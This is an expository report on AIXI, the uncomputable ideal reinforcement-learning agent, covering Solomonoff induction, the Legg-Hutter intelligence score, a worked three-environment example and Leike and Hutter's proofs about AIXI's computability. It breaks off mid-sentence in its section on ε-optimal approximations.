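# AIXI, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent, and why every computable approximation of it can be improved on

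## Background: agents, programs and three meanings of "beaten"

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. The agent starts out knowing nothing about the world it acts in. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives the simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as it gains experience, and at each step takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation requires facts about programs that no program can work out in general. Computers can at best run an approximation, which raises the questions of how good an approximation can get and whether there is a best one.

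AIXI is impractical, but it is of interest because it sits at the upper end of the scale of intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on machine intelligence beyond the human level, treat AIXI as the best understood formal limit of what any intelligent system could do. They concede that the theory has not yielded practical algorithms that scale, and compare it with thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. Yudkowsky and Muhia, in *AIXI*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, call it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", after the frictionless objects in physics exercises, which are unrealistic but which a student has to master before harder cases make sense.

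AIXI builds on a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. The method considers every program that reproduces the symbols seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible next symbol. Solomonoff's method only predicts, so Hutter combined it with sequential decision theory, which Richard Bellman had developed in the 1950s for choosing actions when the probabilities are known. Hutter published the resulting agent in 2000 and a book-length treatment, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he credited Epicurus with the principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, Ockham with the preference for simple ones, Turing with the class of hypotheses, Kolmogorov with the measure of simplicity, and Bayes with the rule for revising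 the weights. By then Joel Veness and colleagues had built a working approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small form of poker without prior knowledge of the rules. The current textbook, by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, appeared in 2024.

### The interaction loop

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis written under Hutter, sets out the formal framework. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment answers with a percept eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Then the next step begins. If the agent is a robot, its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, and its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot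 has reached some goal. The history before step t is the complete record up to that point:

hₜ = a₁e₁ a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁

A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

The rule may also randomise, mapping the history to a probability for each action. "Agent" and "policy" mean the same thing in this literature, so two programs that behave the same way after every possible history are the same agent, even if they work differently inside. An environment maps a history and an action to the next percept, or to probabilities for the possible percepts. ν stands for an arbitrary environment and μ for the one the agent is actually in.

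These definitions use the whole history because a shorter summary might not be enough. Much of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next choice. Most games on the old Atari 2600 console fit that assumption if the last four screen images count as one observation. AIXI's setting does not make this assumption, so what happens now may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago. The environment may also contain traps, where one wrong action forfeits all later reward. The agent has no description of μ, which would let it plan by computation alone. It has to learn about μ by acting, and some of its actions may be irreversible.

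To compare policies one needs a single number for an endless stream of rewards. A plain sum may grow without bound, so a discount function gives each step t a weight γₜ such that the weights have a finite total. The most common choice is geometric:

γₜ = γᵗ, with γ a constant between 0 and 1

The constant fixes how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At γ = 0.99, 99 per cent of the weight that remains at any moment falls on the next 459 steps, and whatever lies beyond them can change the total by at most a hundredth. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is then its expected discounted reward, divided by the total weight:

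V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

Here E is the average over any randomness in the policy and the environment. The division keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. If γ = 0.9, a policy whose rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has value 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Delaying those rewards by one step lowers the value to about 0.47. Starting the same formula at step t instead of step 1 gives the value of continuing from a history hₜ.

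The optimal value in an environment is the highest value any policy attains there. A policy is ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the optimum. Every environment has an optimal policy if the agent has finitely many actions and possible percepts, and rewards and discount weights behave as above. But the optimum depends on the environment, and Leike stresses that telling an agent to earn as much as possible in an unknown environment doesn't settle how to weigh a gain in one environment against a loss in another. Much of the disagreement about which agents are "better" starts from this unsettled question.

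The framework also treats the agent as separate from its environment, interacting with it only through actions and percepts. This matters when agents meet. The separation suits a chess program well enough but a robot less well, because the robot's processor is part of the world it acts on.

### Programs, and what they can compute

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape to write on. A universal Turing machine U can imitate every other Turing machine. For each machine T, there is a string of bits p, called a program, such that running U on p and any input x gives the same output as running T on x. An ordinary computer would be universal if its memory were unlimited. By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, so if each program of n bits is given the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights of all programs add up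 to at most 1.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because they have no pattern for a shorter program to exploit. The complexity of an environment is likewise the length of the shortest program that picks it out of a standard list of all environments. These values depend on the choice of U, but switching to another universal machine changes them by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. Theorists often ignore this constant, though Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more than a minor problem in practice.

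A function is computable if some program halts on every input and outputs the correct answer or, if the answer is a real number, an approximation as close as the user asks for. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its percepts, or their probabilities, to the same standard. This class is very large. Leike argues that it probably includes the physical world, because a program can calculate what today's main physical theories, quantum mechanics and general relativity, predict, and nobody has found signs of uncomputable physics. Genewein and colleagues make the same assumption but note that Roger Penrose disagrees.

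The halting problem is the standard example of something that is not computable. The problem is to say, given a program p, whether p eventually stops or runs for ever. No program answers this correctly for every p, a result that goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s. Yet a simple procedure always ends up with the correct answer. It starts with the answer "no" and runs p step by step. If p stops, it changes the answer to "yes" and leaves it there, so the answer changes at most once. But as long as the answer is "no", an observer cannot tell whether it is final.

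Functions that allow a procedure of this kind are limit computable. A function f is limit computable if there is a computable function φ such that φ(x, k), the guess after k rounds of work, tends to f(x) as k grows. If the answers are actions, or "yes" and "no", the guesses change only finitely many times. If the answers are real numbers, the guesses may keep getting closer forever. In both cases, the procedure gives no signal that it has reached the answer. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is another example. One can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. This number never increases and eventually reaches K(x), but a shorter program that is still running may still print x.

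Leike compares such procedures to "anytime algorithms", which a user may interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. He argues that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything beyond that level. He also shows that AIXI is not limit computable, though some ε-optimal versions of it are. The distinction also gives "computable approximation" a definite meaning. Interrupting an anytime procedure after a fixed number of rounds, k, gives a program that always halts with an action, and so a computable policy. A larger k gives another computable policy, perhaps a better one, but nothing in the procedure shows when k is large enough.

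### Three ways to beat an agent

The claim at issue is that for every computable approximation of AIXI, there is another program that beats it. This does not mean that one program beats all the rest, because that program would also be computable, and another would beat it. "Beats" has at least three meanings, and evidence for the claim in one sense is not evidence for it in the others.

One agent beats another on average if it has the higher Legg-Hutter score, which is its value averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Both scores use the same weights. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is unbeatable only in this sense. No agent has a higher average, but AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. Because scores are numbers, any two agents can be compared, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The weights depend on the choice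 of universal machine, so a different machine may rank agents differently.

One agent beats another in an environment if it earns more there. This is a weak sense of "beaten", because an agent can achieve it by luck. In an environment where only one of two buttons pays, an agent that always presses the left button will earn more than a careful agent that tries both if the left button pays, but it will earn nothing if the right one does.

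AIXI itself can lose in this way. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has the maximal Legg-Hutter score, but that Laurent Orseau had shown there are computable environments in which it never comes to act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, with an unfortunate choice of starting weights, AIXI follows a given policy forever, as long as that policy earns reasonably high reward, even where a better one is available. A modest program that happens to follow the better policy would beat AIXI there, but its average score would be no higher than AIXI's.

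One agent beats another head to head if it wins when the two play each other. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at Go. The same program cannot play chess, so its victory is little evidence of how well it would do on average over a wide range of tasks. In a match, unlike a comparison in one environment, the two agents face different environments, because each one's environment contains the other. Match results also don't always form a ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats always playing rock, which beats always playing scissors, which beats always playing paper. Matches pose a further problem for AIXI, which considers only computable environments. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI cannot represent an opponent of its own kind.

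The word "dominate" also causes confusion. In ordinary speech, a dominant agent is one that wins. In the mathematics behind AIXI, domination is a relation between two assignments of probability: Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every string x. The constant may be very small. Solomonoff's predictor dominates every computable assignment of probability because it includes each of them with some positive weight, which lets it learn from the data which of them is right. Two assignments can even dominate each other, so domination does not imply winning or earning more reward. For example, if one assignment mixes two predictors in equal parts and another mixes the same two in the ratio of one to three, each mixture gives every string at least half the probability that the other gives it.

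## Defining AIXI and working out its choice in a small case

AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictions with decision theory in a one-line formula. When there are only three possible environments, a reader can check the agent's choices by hand.

### Weighting environments by program length

Suppose someone feeds a universal Turing machine U with random bits, tossing a fair coin for each one. The tosses spell out a given program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that the machine's output begins with a string x is therefore

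M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Solomonoff's prediction for the next symbol follows by division: the probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). A program of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20 bits.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) bounds the total error of these predictions. Take any sequence that a program can generate, such as the binary digits of π, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. At each step, the shortfall is 1 minus the probability M gives to the correct next symbol. The squares of these shortfalls, summed over the whole infinite sequence, come to at most ½ · ln 2 · K, or about 0.35 K. For a 100-bit program, the total is at most 35. Because the total is finite, the shortfall must shrink to zero. The bound holds because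 the shortest program contributes 2^(−K) to M, so the product of the probabilities M gives to the correct symbols can never fall below 2^(−K). Too many large shortfalls would push the product below that figure. A similar bound holds for random sequences, provided a program can compute their probabilities.

An agent's percepts depend on its actions, so a program that describes an environment has to read actions as well as print percepts. It reads a₁, prints e₁, reads a₂, prints e₂, and so on, and it may not look ahead at actions the agent has yet to take. The universal mixture adds up all such environments:

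ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum of w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) over all environments ν

The double bar means "if the agent takes these actions". The mixture predicts only percepts, not the agent's own actions. The usual weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the complexity of the environment. One can also sum 2^(−ℓ(p)) over programs instead of environments, as in Solomonoff's formula. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* treats the two forms as equivalent though not necessarily equal, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that in sequence prediction they agree up to a constant factor. Hutter explains that using program length instead of complexity does no harm, because every environment has a program whose length is close to its complexity.

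Some of the programs in the sum eventually stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and earns nothing more. They illustrate this with an environment where action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction and otherwise gives a reward of 2. With discount weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always taking action 1 earns 1 in total. Always taking action 2 earns only 2/3, although it would earn 2 if it were safe. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they work out an alternative in which it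 represents complete ignorance about what comes next. This report's formulas follow the standard definition of value, which counts the missing probability as zero reward.

As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule revises the weights. After a history h, the weight of an environment is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that ν and the mixture gave to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. If an environment is deterministic, ν(h) is either 1 or 0. Then one wrong percept eliminates it, and the survivors keep their weights relative to each other. If an environment is noisy, its weight drifts. Suppose one environment gave the latest percept a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3. The first then triples its weight relative to the second.

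### From predictions to actions

Let the agent live for m steps. On the last step the choice is easy: for each action, average the possible rewards using the current weights, and take the action with the highest average. On the step before, the agent has to consider the reward it will get at once and also what it will then be able to earn on the last step, given what it will have seen by then. Working backwards in this way gives the highest expected reward from any history:

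V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · [r + V*(hae)]

Here ξ(e | ha) is the mixture's probability for the next percept e if the agent takes action a after h, r is the reward contained in e, and V* is zero after step m. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax, because it alternates between expectation and maximisation. Hutter uses chess to show why the agent must look ahead. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at the end of each game it wins. If it maximised only the next reward, it would rate most moves equally and play very badly.

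Unfolding the recursion and writing out the mixture gives the formula in Hutter's 2012 survey, adapted here to the notation above:

aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{eₜ} … max{aₘ} Σ{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ{p} 2^(−ℓ(p))

Each operation runs over the variable in its braces. The last sum is over every program p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ, meaning that p outputs the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the weight of one program. The sum in front of it adds the weights of all programs that would produce one particular past and future. The first t−1 actions and percepts are those that have occurred, so a program that would have printed different percepts contributes nothing. The formula therefore updates on evidence without a separate step. The bracket (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of that future. Past rewards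 are left out because no choice can change them.

The alternating operations work backward from the last step to the present. Σ{eₘ} averages over the last percept, max{aₘ} picks the best last action, and so on. The first operation in the formula is argmax instead of max because the agent needs the best action, not its expected reward. If two actions tie, either will do. Dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn the weights into probabilities, but the formula omits this step because the divisor is the same for every action. Noisy environments need no special treatment because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. For an agent without a fixed lifetime, the discount weights γₜ multiply the rewards.

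Maximising and averaging have to alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the previous percept. If all the maximisations came first, the agent would have to commit to a complete list of actions in advance, whereas putting all the averaging sums first would let it know the environment's responses before acting. The example below shows the difference numerically.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the same definition more compactly. The agent follows the policy that is optimal in a mixture of environments, formed from any countable class by giving each environment a positive weight. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, but the definition also works for a class of three.

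### Why AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, derive their score from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to do well in a wide range of environments. In symbols, an agent's score is

Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν) over all environments ν

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligence tests already favour simplicity. Anyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers just as well and continues with 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because the two can differ. An environment with an intricate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex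 but easy.

Their original version does not discount rewards. Discounting would have given a different measure of intelligence for each value of the discount constant, so they instead required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. Later work, including *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, uses discounted values and the larger class of environments, which includes those that may stop producing percepts.

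That AIXI comes out on top follows in two steps. First, a policy's value in a mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the environments that make up the mixture, just as the expected winnings from a randomly drawn lottery are the average of the expected winnings from each lottery. So the score of a policy is simply its value in the universal mixture:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

Second, AIXI is by definition a policy that maximises V(π, ξ), so no policy has a higher score. This argument works only if the agent and the measure use the same weights, and so the same universal machine. Even AIXI scores below 1, because the class includes a computable environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does. The class also includes an environment that always gives the maximum reward, so no agent scores 0.

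Hutter defends AIXI's optimality, which may look empty because it follows from the definition, by comparison with the bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. The traditional Bayesian solution assumes a prior over the odds and maximises expected winnings under it. Many statisticians call this solution optimal, although it is optimal only given the prior. On this view, AIXI is optimal in the same sense, and it remains to prove how much an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in.

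The best choice under the prior also doesn't always turn out well. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived, but "Yes" was still the intelligent answer given the evidence from the earlier rounds.

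### Three environments and two actions

Suppose only three environments are possible, with programs 2, 3 and 4 bits long. Their raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 7/16. Dividing by this total gives weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. At each step the agent takes action A or B and observes only the reward.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 4/7 | 0.5 | 0 |
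| Second | 3 bits | 2/7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third | 4 bits | 1/7 | 0.5, until the agent tries B | 0, and ends all later reward |

The agent acts for m steps, and rewards are undiscounted. Always taking A earns 0.5m in every environment. Taking A also gives the agent no information about which environment it is in, because all three respond to A in the same way.

Now suppose the agent tries B first. If B pays 1, only the second environment is left, and the agent keeps taking B until the end, for a total of m. If B pays 0, the second environment drops out. The first then has a weight of 4/5 and the third 1/5. B can earn nothing more in either, so the agent switches to A. In the first environment this brings in 0.5 on each of the remaining m−1 steps, and in the third it brings in nothing. The expected total is

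4/7 · 0.5(m − 1) + 2/7 · m + 1/7 · 0 = 4m/7 − 2/7

| Steps m | Always A | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.43 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 56.86 |

AIXI takes A if its lifetime is shorter than four steps and B if it is longer. At exactly four steps, the two plans tie. Waiting before trying B does not help, because each step of delay lowers the expected total by 1/14. With geometric discounting instead of a fixed lifetime, the plans tie at γ = 0.75. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1−γ) as a measure of how far ahead an agent looks, and at γ = 0.75 it is also 4.

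The threshold depends on how B's average loss on the first step compares with its average gain on later steps. On the first step, B gives an average reward of 2/7, which is 3/14 less than the 0.5 from A. On each later step, the agent has a 2/7 chance of receiving 0.5 more than A would have given it, and a 1/7 chance of receiving 0.5 less because it has fallen into the trap. The average gain per later step is therefore 1/14, so three later steps make up for the initial loss. In total, trying B first gives on average (m − 4)/14 more reward than always taking A.

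AIXI explores in this way without the bonus that many reinforcement-learning systems add to the reward for trying something new. Those systems would otherwise settle too early on whatever has worked so far. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI's planning takes into account what the agent will do with new information, so an action that is likely to reduce its uncertainty in a useful way already has a high expected reward. AIXI stops exploring when nothing useful is left to find out. In the example, it gives up B for good after one reward of 0. A bonus can also cause too much exploration. If the agent received an extra 0.1 for its first use of B, it would try B even with only three steps left, and its expected reward, not counting the bonus, would fall from 1.50 to 1.43.

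The example also shows why maximising and averaging have to alternate. At m = 10, an agent that had to choose all ten actions in advance could do no better than ten A's, for a total of 5. An agent that knew its environment from the start would take A in the first and third and B in the second, for an average of 6.43. AIXI gets 5.43. It does better than the fixed plan because it can react to what it sees, but it gets 1 less than the informed agent because it starts without knowing its environment and has to give up some reward to learn about it.

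Broken down by environment, the totals at m = 10 look less flattering for AIXI:

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| AIXI | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 5.43 |

The agent that always takes A beats AIXI in two of the three environments, including the most probable one, and those two have 5/7 of the weight. AIXI still scores higher on average because its gain in the second environment outweighs its losses in the other two. The average scores are 0.543 for AIXI and 0.5 for the agent that always takes A, after dividing by ten to fit the scale from 0 to 1.

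The full AIXI would also have to consider every other program that fits the rewards, including ones in which B gives a reward only on the seventh attempt, or in which A stops giving rewards at a later step. These programs would shift the threshold away from four steps, but the calculation would have the same form.

### What AIXI learns about its environment

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no policy has a higher expected reward given the starting weights, either at the start or at any later point. Hutter calls one policy at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the mixture is at least as high after every history, so AIXI is at the top of this order. Expected reward here is calculated using the agent's own weights, so the result doesn't by itself guarantee that AIXI will learn to do well in its actual environment.

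Part of that guarantee holds. If the true environment μ is computable, the mixture's predictions about the results of the agent's actual actions approach the true probabilities, with probability 1. The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff's predictor. The mixture gives μ some positive weight, and this limits the mixture's total expected error in predicting percepts. Researchers call this on-policy learning. AIXI learns what its own behaviour leads to, but in general it doesn't learn what would have followed from actions it never takes.

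Over its three-step lifetime, the agent in the example takes A every time. It predicts A's reward perfectly from the start, but the weights stay at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 because nothing it sees favours one environment over another. The mixture therefore still predicts an average reward of 2/7 for B, although B's true reward is always 0 or always 1. The error is permanent because perfect predictions about A do nothing to correct it. Hutter needs a further condition to show that AIXI's choices approach those of an agent that knows μ. Under this condition, predictions about the actions not taken improve along with those about the actions taken. He concedes that some environments of practical interest do not meet it.

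A pure predictor does not have this problem, since it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. Hutter shows how large the difference can be with a class of environments in which exactly one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Any agent that doesn't know the right action can only try one after another, so it makes at least N − 1 mistakes in some environment of the class. With about a million actions, specifying the right one takes roughly 20 bits. A Solomonoff predictor makes at most a small multiple of 20 mistakes on a deterministic sequence of that complexity, while the agent may need close to a million attempts.

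Even with unlimited time, an agent cannot always recover from a bad first action. In another of Hutter's examples, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and two environments differ only in which action leads to which reward. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in risks choosing the action that leads to 0. So no policy, including AIXI's, can approach the best attainable reward in every computable environment.

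Restricting the class of environments allows a stronger result. Hutter reports a proof that if some single policy eventually earns as much per step, on average, as an informed agent in every environment of the class, then so does a version of the Bayesian agent for that class, built in the same way as AIXI. Such a policy exists for bandit problems, repeated games and many Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent, but not for the class of all computable environments, because some of them contain traps. AIXI itself is only guaranteed to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

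## Proving that no program can be AIXI

AIXI's formula defines a best action after every history, but no program can compute that action in every case. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this in half a page and spends most of its length measuring how uncomputable AIXI is. The journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), extends and corrects these results.

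### Where the calculation fails

A program can estimate Solomonoff's M(x) in much the same way as K(x), by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The estimate never falls, and it converges to M(x). Functions that a program can approach from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. The estimate is always a lower bound on M(x), but no program can compute upper bounds that converge to M(x). The universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable for the same reason, so it belongs to the class of environments it mixes over. The AIXI agent, however, is not lower semicomputable, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out.

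Prediction needs a ratio of two such quantities, M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising numbers can rise or fall. Suppose the first program found to print x is 8 bits long and continues with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 1. If a 6-bit program later prints x followed by a 0, it has four times the weight, so the estimate drops to 1/5. If a 5-bit program then prints x followed by a 1, the estimate rises to 9/13 (about 0.69). The estimates converge because M(x) is greater than zero, so the conditional probability is limit computable, but it isn't lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter give a short proof of this by Tom Sterkenburg, who constructs a sequence that defeats the predictor.

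The same reasoning applies to the value of an action, which is also a ratio of two quantities, each of which a program can approach from below. AIXI picks the action with the highest value. If one action is strictly better than the others, the estimates eventually separate, and a program that always picks the action with the highest current estimate settles on the right one. If two actions tie for the highest value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the program may switch between them forever. Either action would do, but the program cannot distinguish a tie from a very small difference.

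Planning by itself is easier to compute. Suppose the agent knows its environment, which is computable and never stops producing percepts, and the discount weights are also computable. Then a program can calculate the value of each action to any required precision by looking far enough ahead. The search is impractically long but finite, so an ε-optimal policy is computable. An exactly optimal policy is in general only limit computable, because actions can tie in value here too.

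### Levels of incomputability

Logicians sort incomputable questions into the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. A question's level depends on how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state it in terms of a property that a program can check. "Does program p halt?" means "is there a number k such that p has stopped after k steps?", which needs one "there is", so it belongs to Σ₁. "Does p run forever?" needs one "for every", so it belongs to Π₁. Questions of the form "for every n, is there a k such that …?" belong to Π₂, and those with "there is" followed by "for every" belong to Σ₂. A question that has both a Σ form and a Π form at the same level belongs to Δ at that level. To classify a function f, logicians ask whether f(x) exceeds a given fraction q.

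The levels that matter for AIXI are these, with examples from prediction wherever there is one:

| Level | What it takes to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁, computable | A program that always answers and stops | Is n a prime number? |
| Σ₁ | A search that ends if the answer is yes | Is M(x) greater than q? |
| Δ₂, limit computable | A program that may revise its answer finitely often | Is M(x1)/M(x) greater than q? |
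| Π₂ | A successful search for every n | Is the weight of x greater than q if only programs that print forever count? |
| Δ₃ | Finitely many revisions, with a halting oracle | The same question, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1 |

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A machine with one could answer every Δ₂ question. Anything above Δ₂, the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach, requires an oracle of some kind. The Π₂ example shows how a small change in a definition can move a problem above Δ₂. Leaving out the programs that eventually stop requires checking that enough weight survives at every length n, and each check requires its own search. Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal machines the resulting weights are not limit computable.

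### The proof that AIXI is not computable

Suppose, for contradiction, that some program computes a policy π that is optimal in the universal mixture. We can then write a program for an environment μ that, at each step, runs π on the history so far and compares the result with the agent's action. The reward is 0 until the first disagreement, and 1 from that step on, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent observes nothing except the reward.

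Since π always halts with an action, μ is computable. The mixture therefore gives it some positive weight w(μ).

Now let π act in μ. It never disagrees with itself, so it earns 0 forever. By the on-policy learning result described above, the mixture's estimate of what π will earn approaches what π does earn in μ, which is nothing. And because π is optimal by assumption, this estimate is also the highest value that the mixture gives to any policy:

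V*(hₜ) = V(π, ξ | hₜ) → 0

Here V(π, ξ | hₜ) is the value of continuing with π after history hₜ. At some step t, then, V*(hₜ) falls below w(μ).

At that same step the agent could take a different action. In μ, this would bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on, which is a value of 1. The mixture cannot dismiss the possibility, because μ has predicted every percept so far with certainty. Its current weight is w(μ) · 1 / ξ(hₜ), and since ξ(hₜ) is at most 1, this is no less than w(μ). So the value of switching to a different action is at least w(μ), even if every other environment in the mixture would pay nothing:

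w(μ) > V*(hₜ) ≥ value of a different action ≥ w(μ)

No number is greater than itself, so the program for π cannot exist.

If w(μ) were 1/1000, for example, the agent would eventually expect less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from carrying on, while any other action would offer at least a 1 in 1000 chance of the full reward forever. An optimal agent would therefore try something else. This contradiction does not arise for AIXI because no program can imitate it. The environment that rewards only departures from AIXI's policy is therefore not computable, and the mixture need not give it any weight.

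Besides the framework's usual conditions (finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite total), the proof assumes that the agent has at least two actions and that the discount weights are lower semicomputable. The mixture must give every computable environment a positive weight. The proof works for any universal machine used to set these weights and any rule the agent uses to break ties. The journal version also requires the remaining discount weights to have a positive total at every step, so that future rewards always count.

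The argument shows that π falls short of the optimum after some history, but the shortfall may be tiny. The program for μ contains the program for π, so if π takes a thousand bits to write down, w(μ) may be as small as about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the shortfall may be no larger than that. The argument therefore does not rule out computable policies that come very close to the optimum.

### Ties, and environments that end

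Leike and Hutter also state that AIXI is not limit computable. The result they prove depends on how one defines value when an environment may stop producing percepts.

Hutter's 2005 book defined value over an infinite lifetime as the limit of the value over a finite horizon as that horizon grows. At each horizon, only futures in which the environment is still running count. Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while action B gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. A has an iterative value of 0 because the environment stops after it, so the agent takes B and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had. The one-line formula for AIXI works the same way up to its last step m, since its sum excludes any program that stops before then, including the rewards that program had already given.

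The recursive value, the alternative to the iterative value, counts every reward as it arrives, even if the environment later ends. This matches what people normally mean by expected reward, and it is also easier to approximate. Because rewards are never negative, a longer horizon can only add to the recursive total (before division by the probability of the history), so a program can approximate that total from below. With the iterative value, a longer horizon can remove a future and all its rewards from the total. A reward counts only if the environment never ends, and whether that is so is a Π₂ question.

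Leike and Hutter prove that the iterative version of AIXI is not even limit computable. They choose the mixture so that, after certain observations, one action gives a reward of ½ forever and the other gives a reward of 1 as long as each search in an endless series succeeds. If a search fails, the environment ends. The better action therefore depends on whether every search succeeds. Any agent whose value is within 1/9 of the optimum has to answer such questions correctly, so it cannot be limit computable. The result holds for a specially built mixture. It is unknown whether iterative AIXI's actions tie infinitely often in some mixtures, which would make the problem even harder.

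For the recursive version, ties between equally good actions are the only obstacle to limit computability, and the proof covers less. Leike and Hutter build a single environment in which two actions are equally good exactly when infinitely many searches all succeed. An agent that is optimal there and prefers the first action in a tie answers Π₂ questions by its choices, so it is not limit computable. But that environment is not the universal mixture. For AIXI itself, with recursive values, they prove that some optimal policy is in Δ₃ and that, on a suitably chosen universal machine, the policy is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. The claim that AIXI is not limit computable is therefore established for the older definition with a suitable mixture, but their results don't settle it for the better, recursive definition.

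### Settling for almost the best action

Few people would mind if an agent chose an action worth 0.5999 over one worth 0.6, and an agent allowed such small losses no longer has to detect ties. Leike and Hutter show that, with recursive values, for every universal machine and every ε greater than 0, some ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable.

They round the values of the actions to a grid, so that tiny differences stop mattering. A program can get the same effect by sticking to its current choice until another action is ahead by some fixed margin. After a given history, it would work in rounds:

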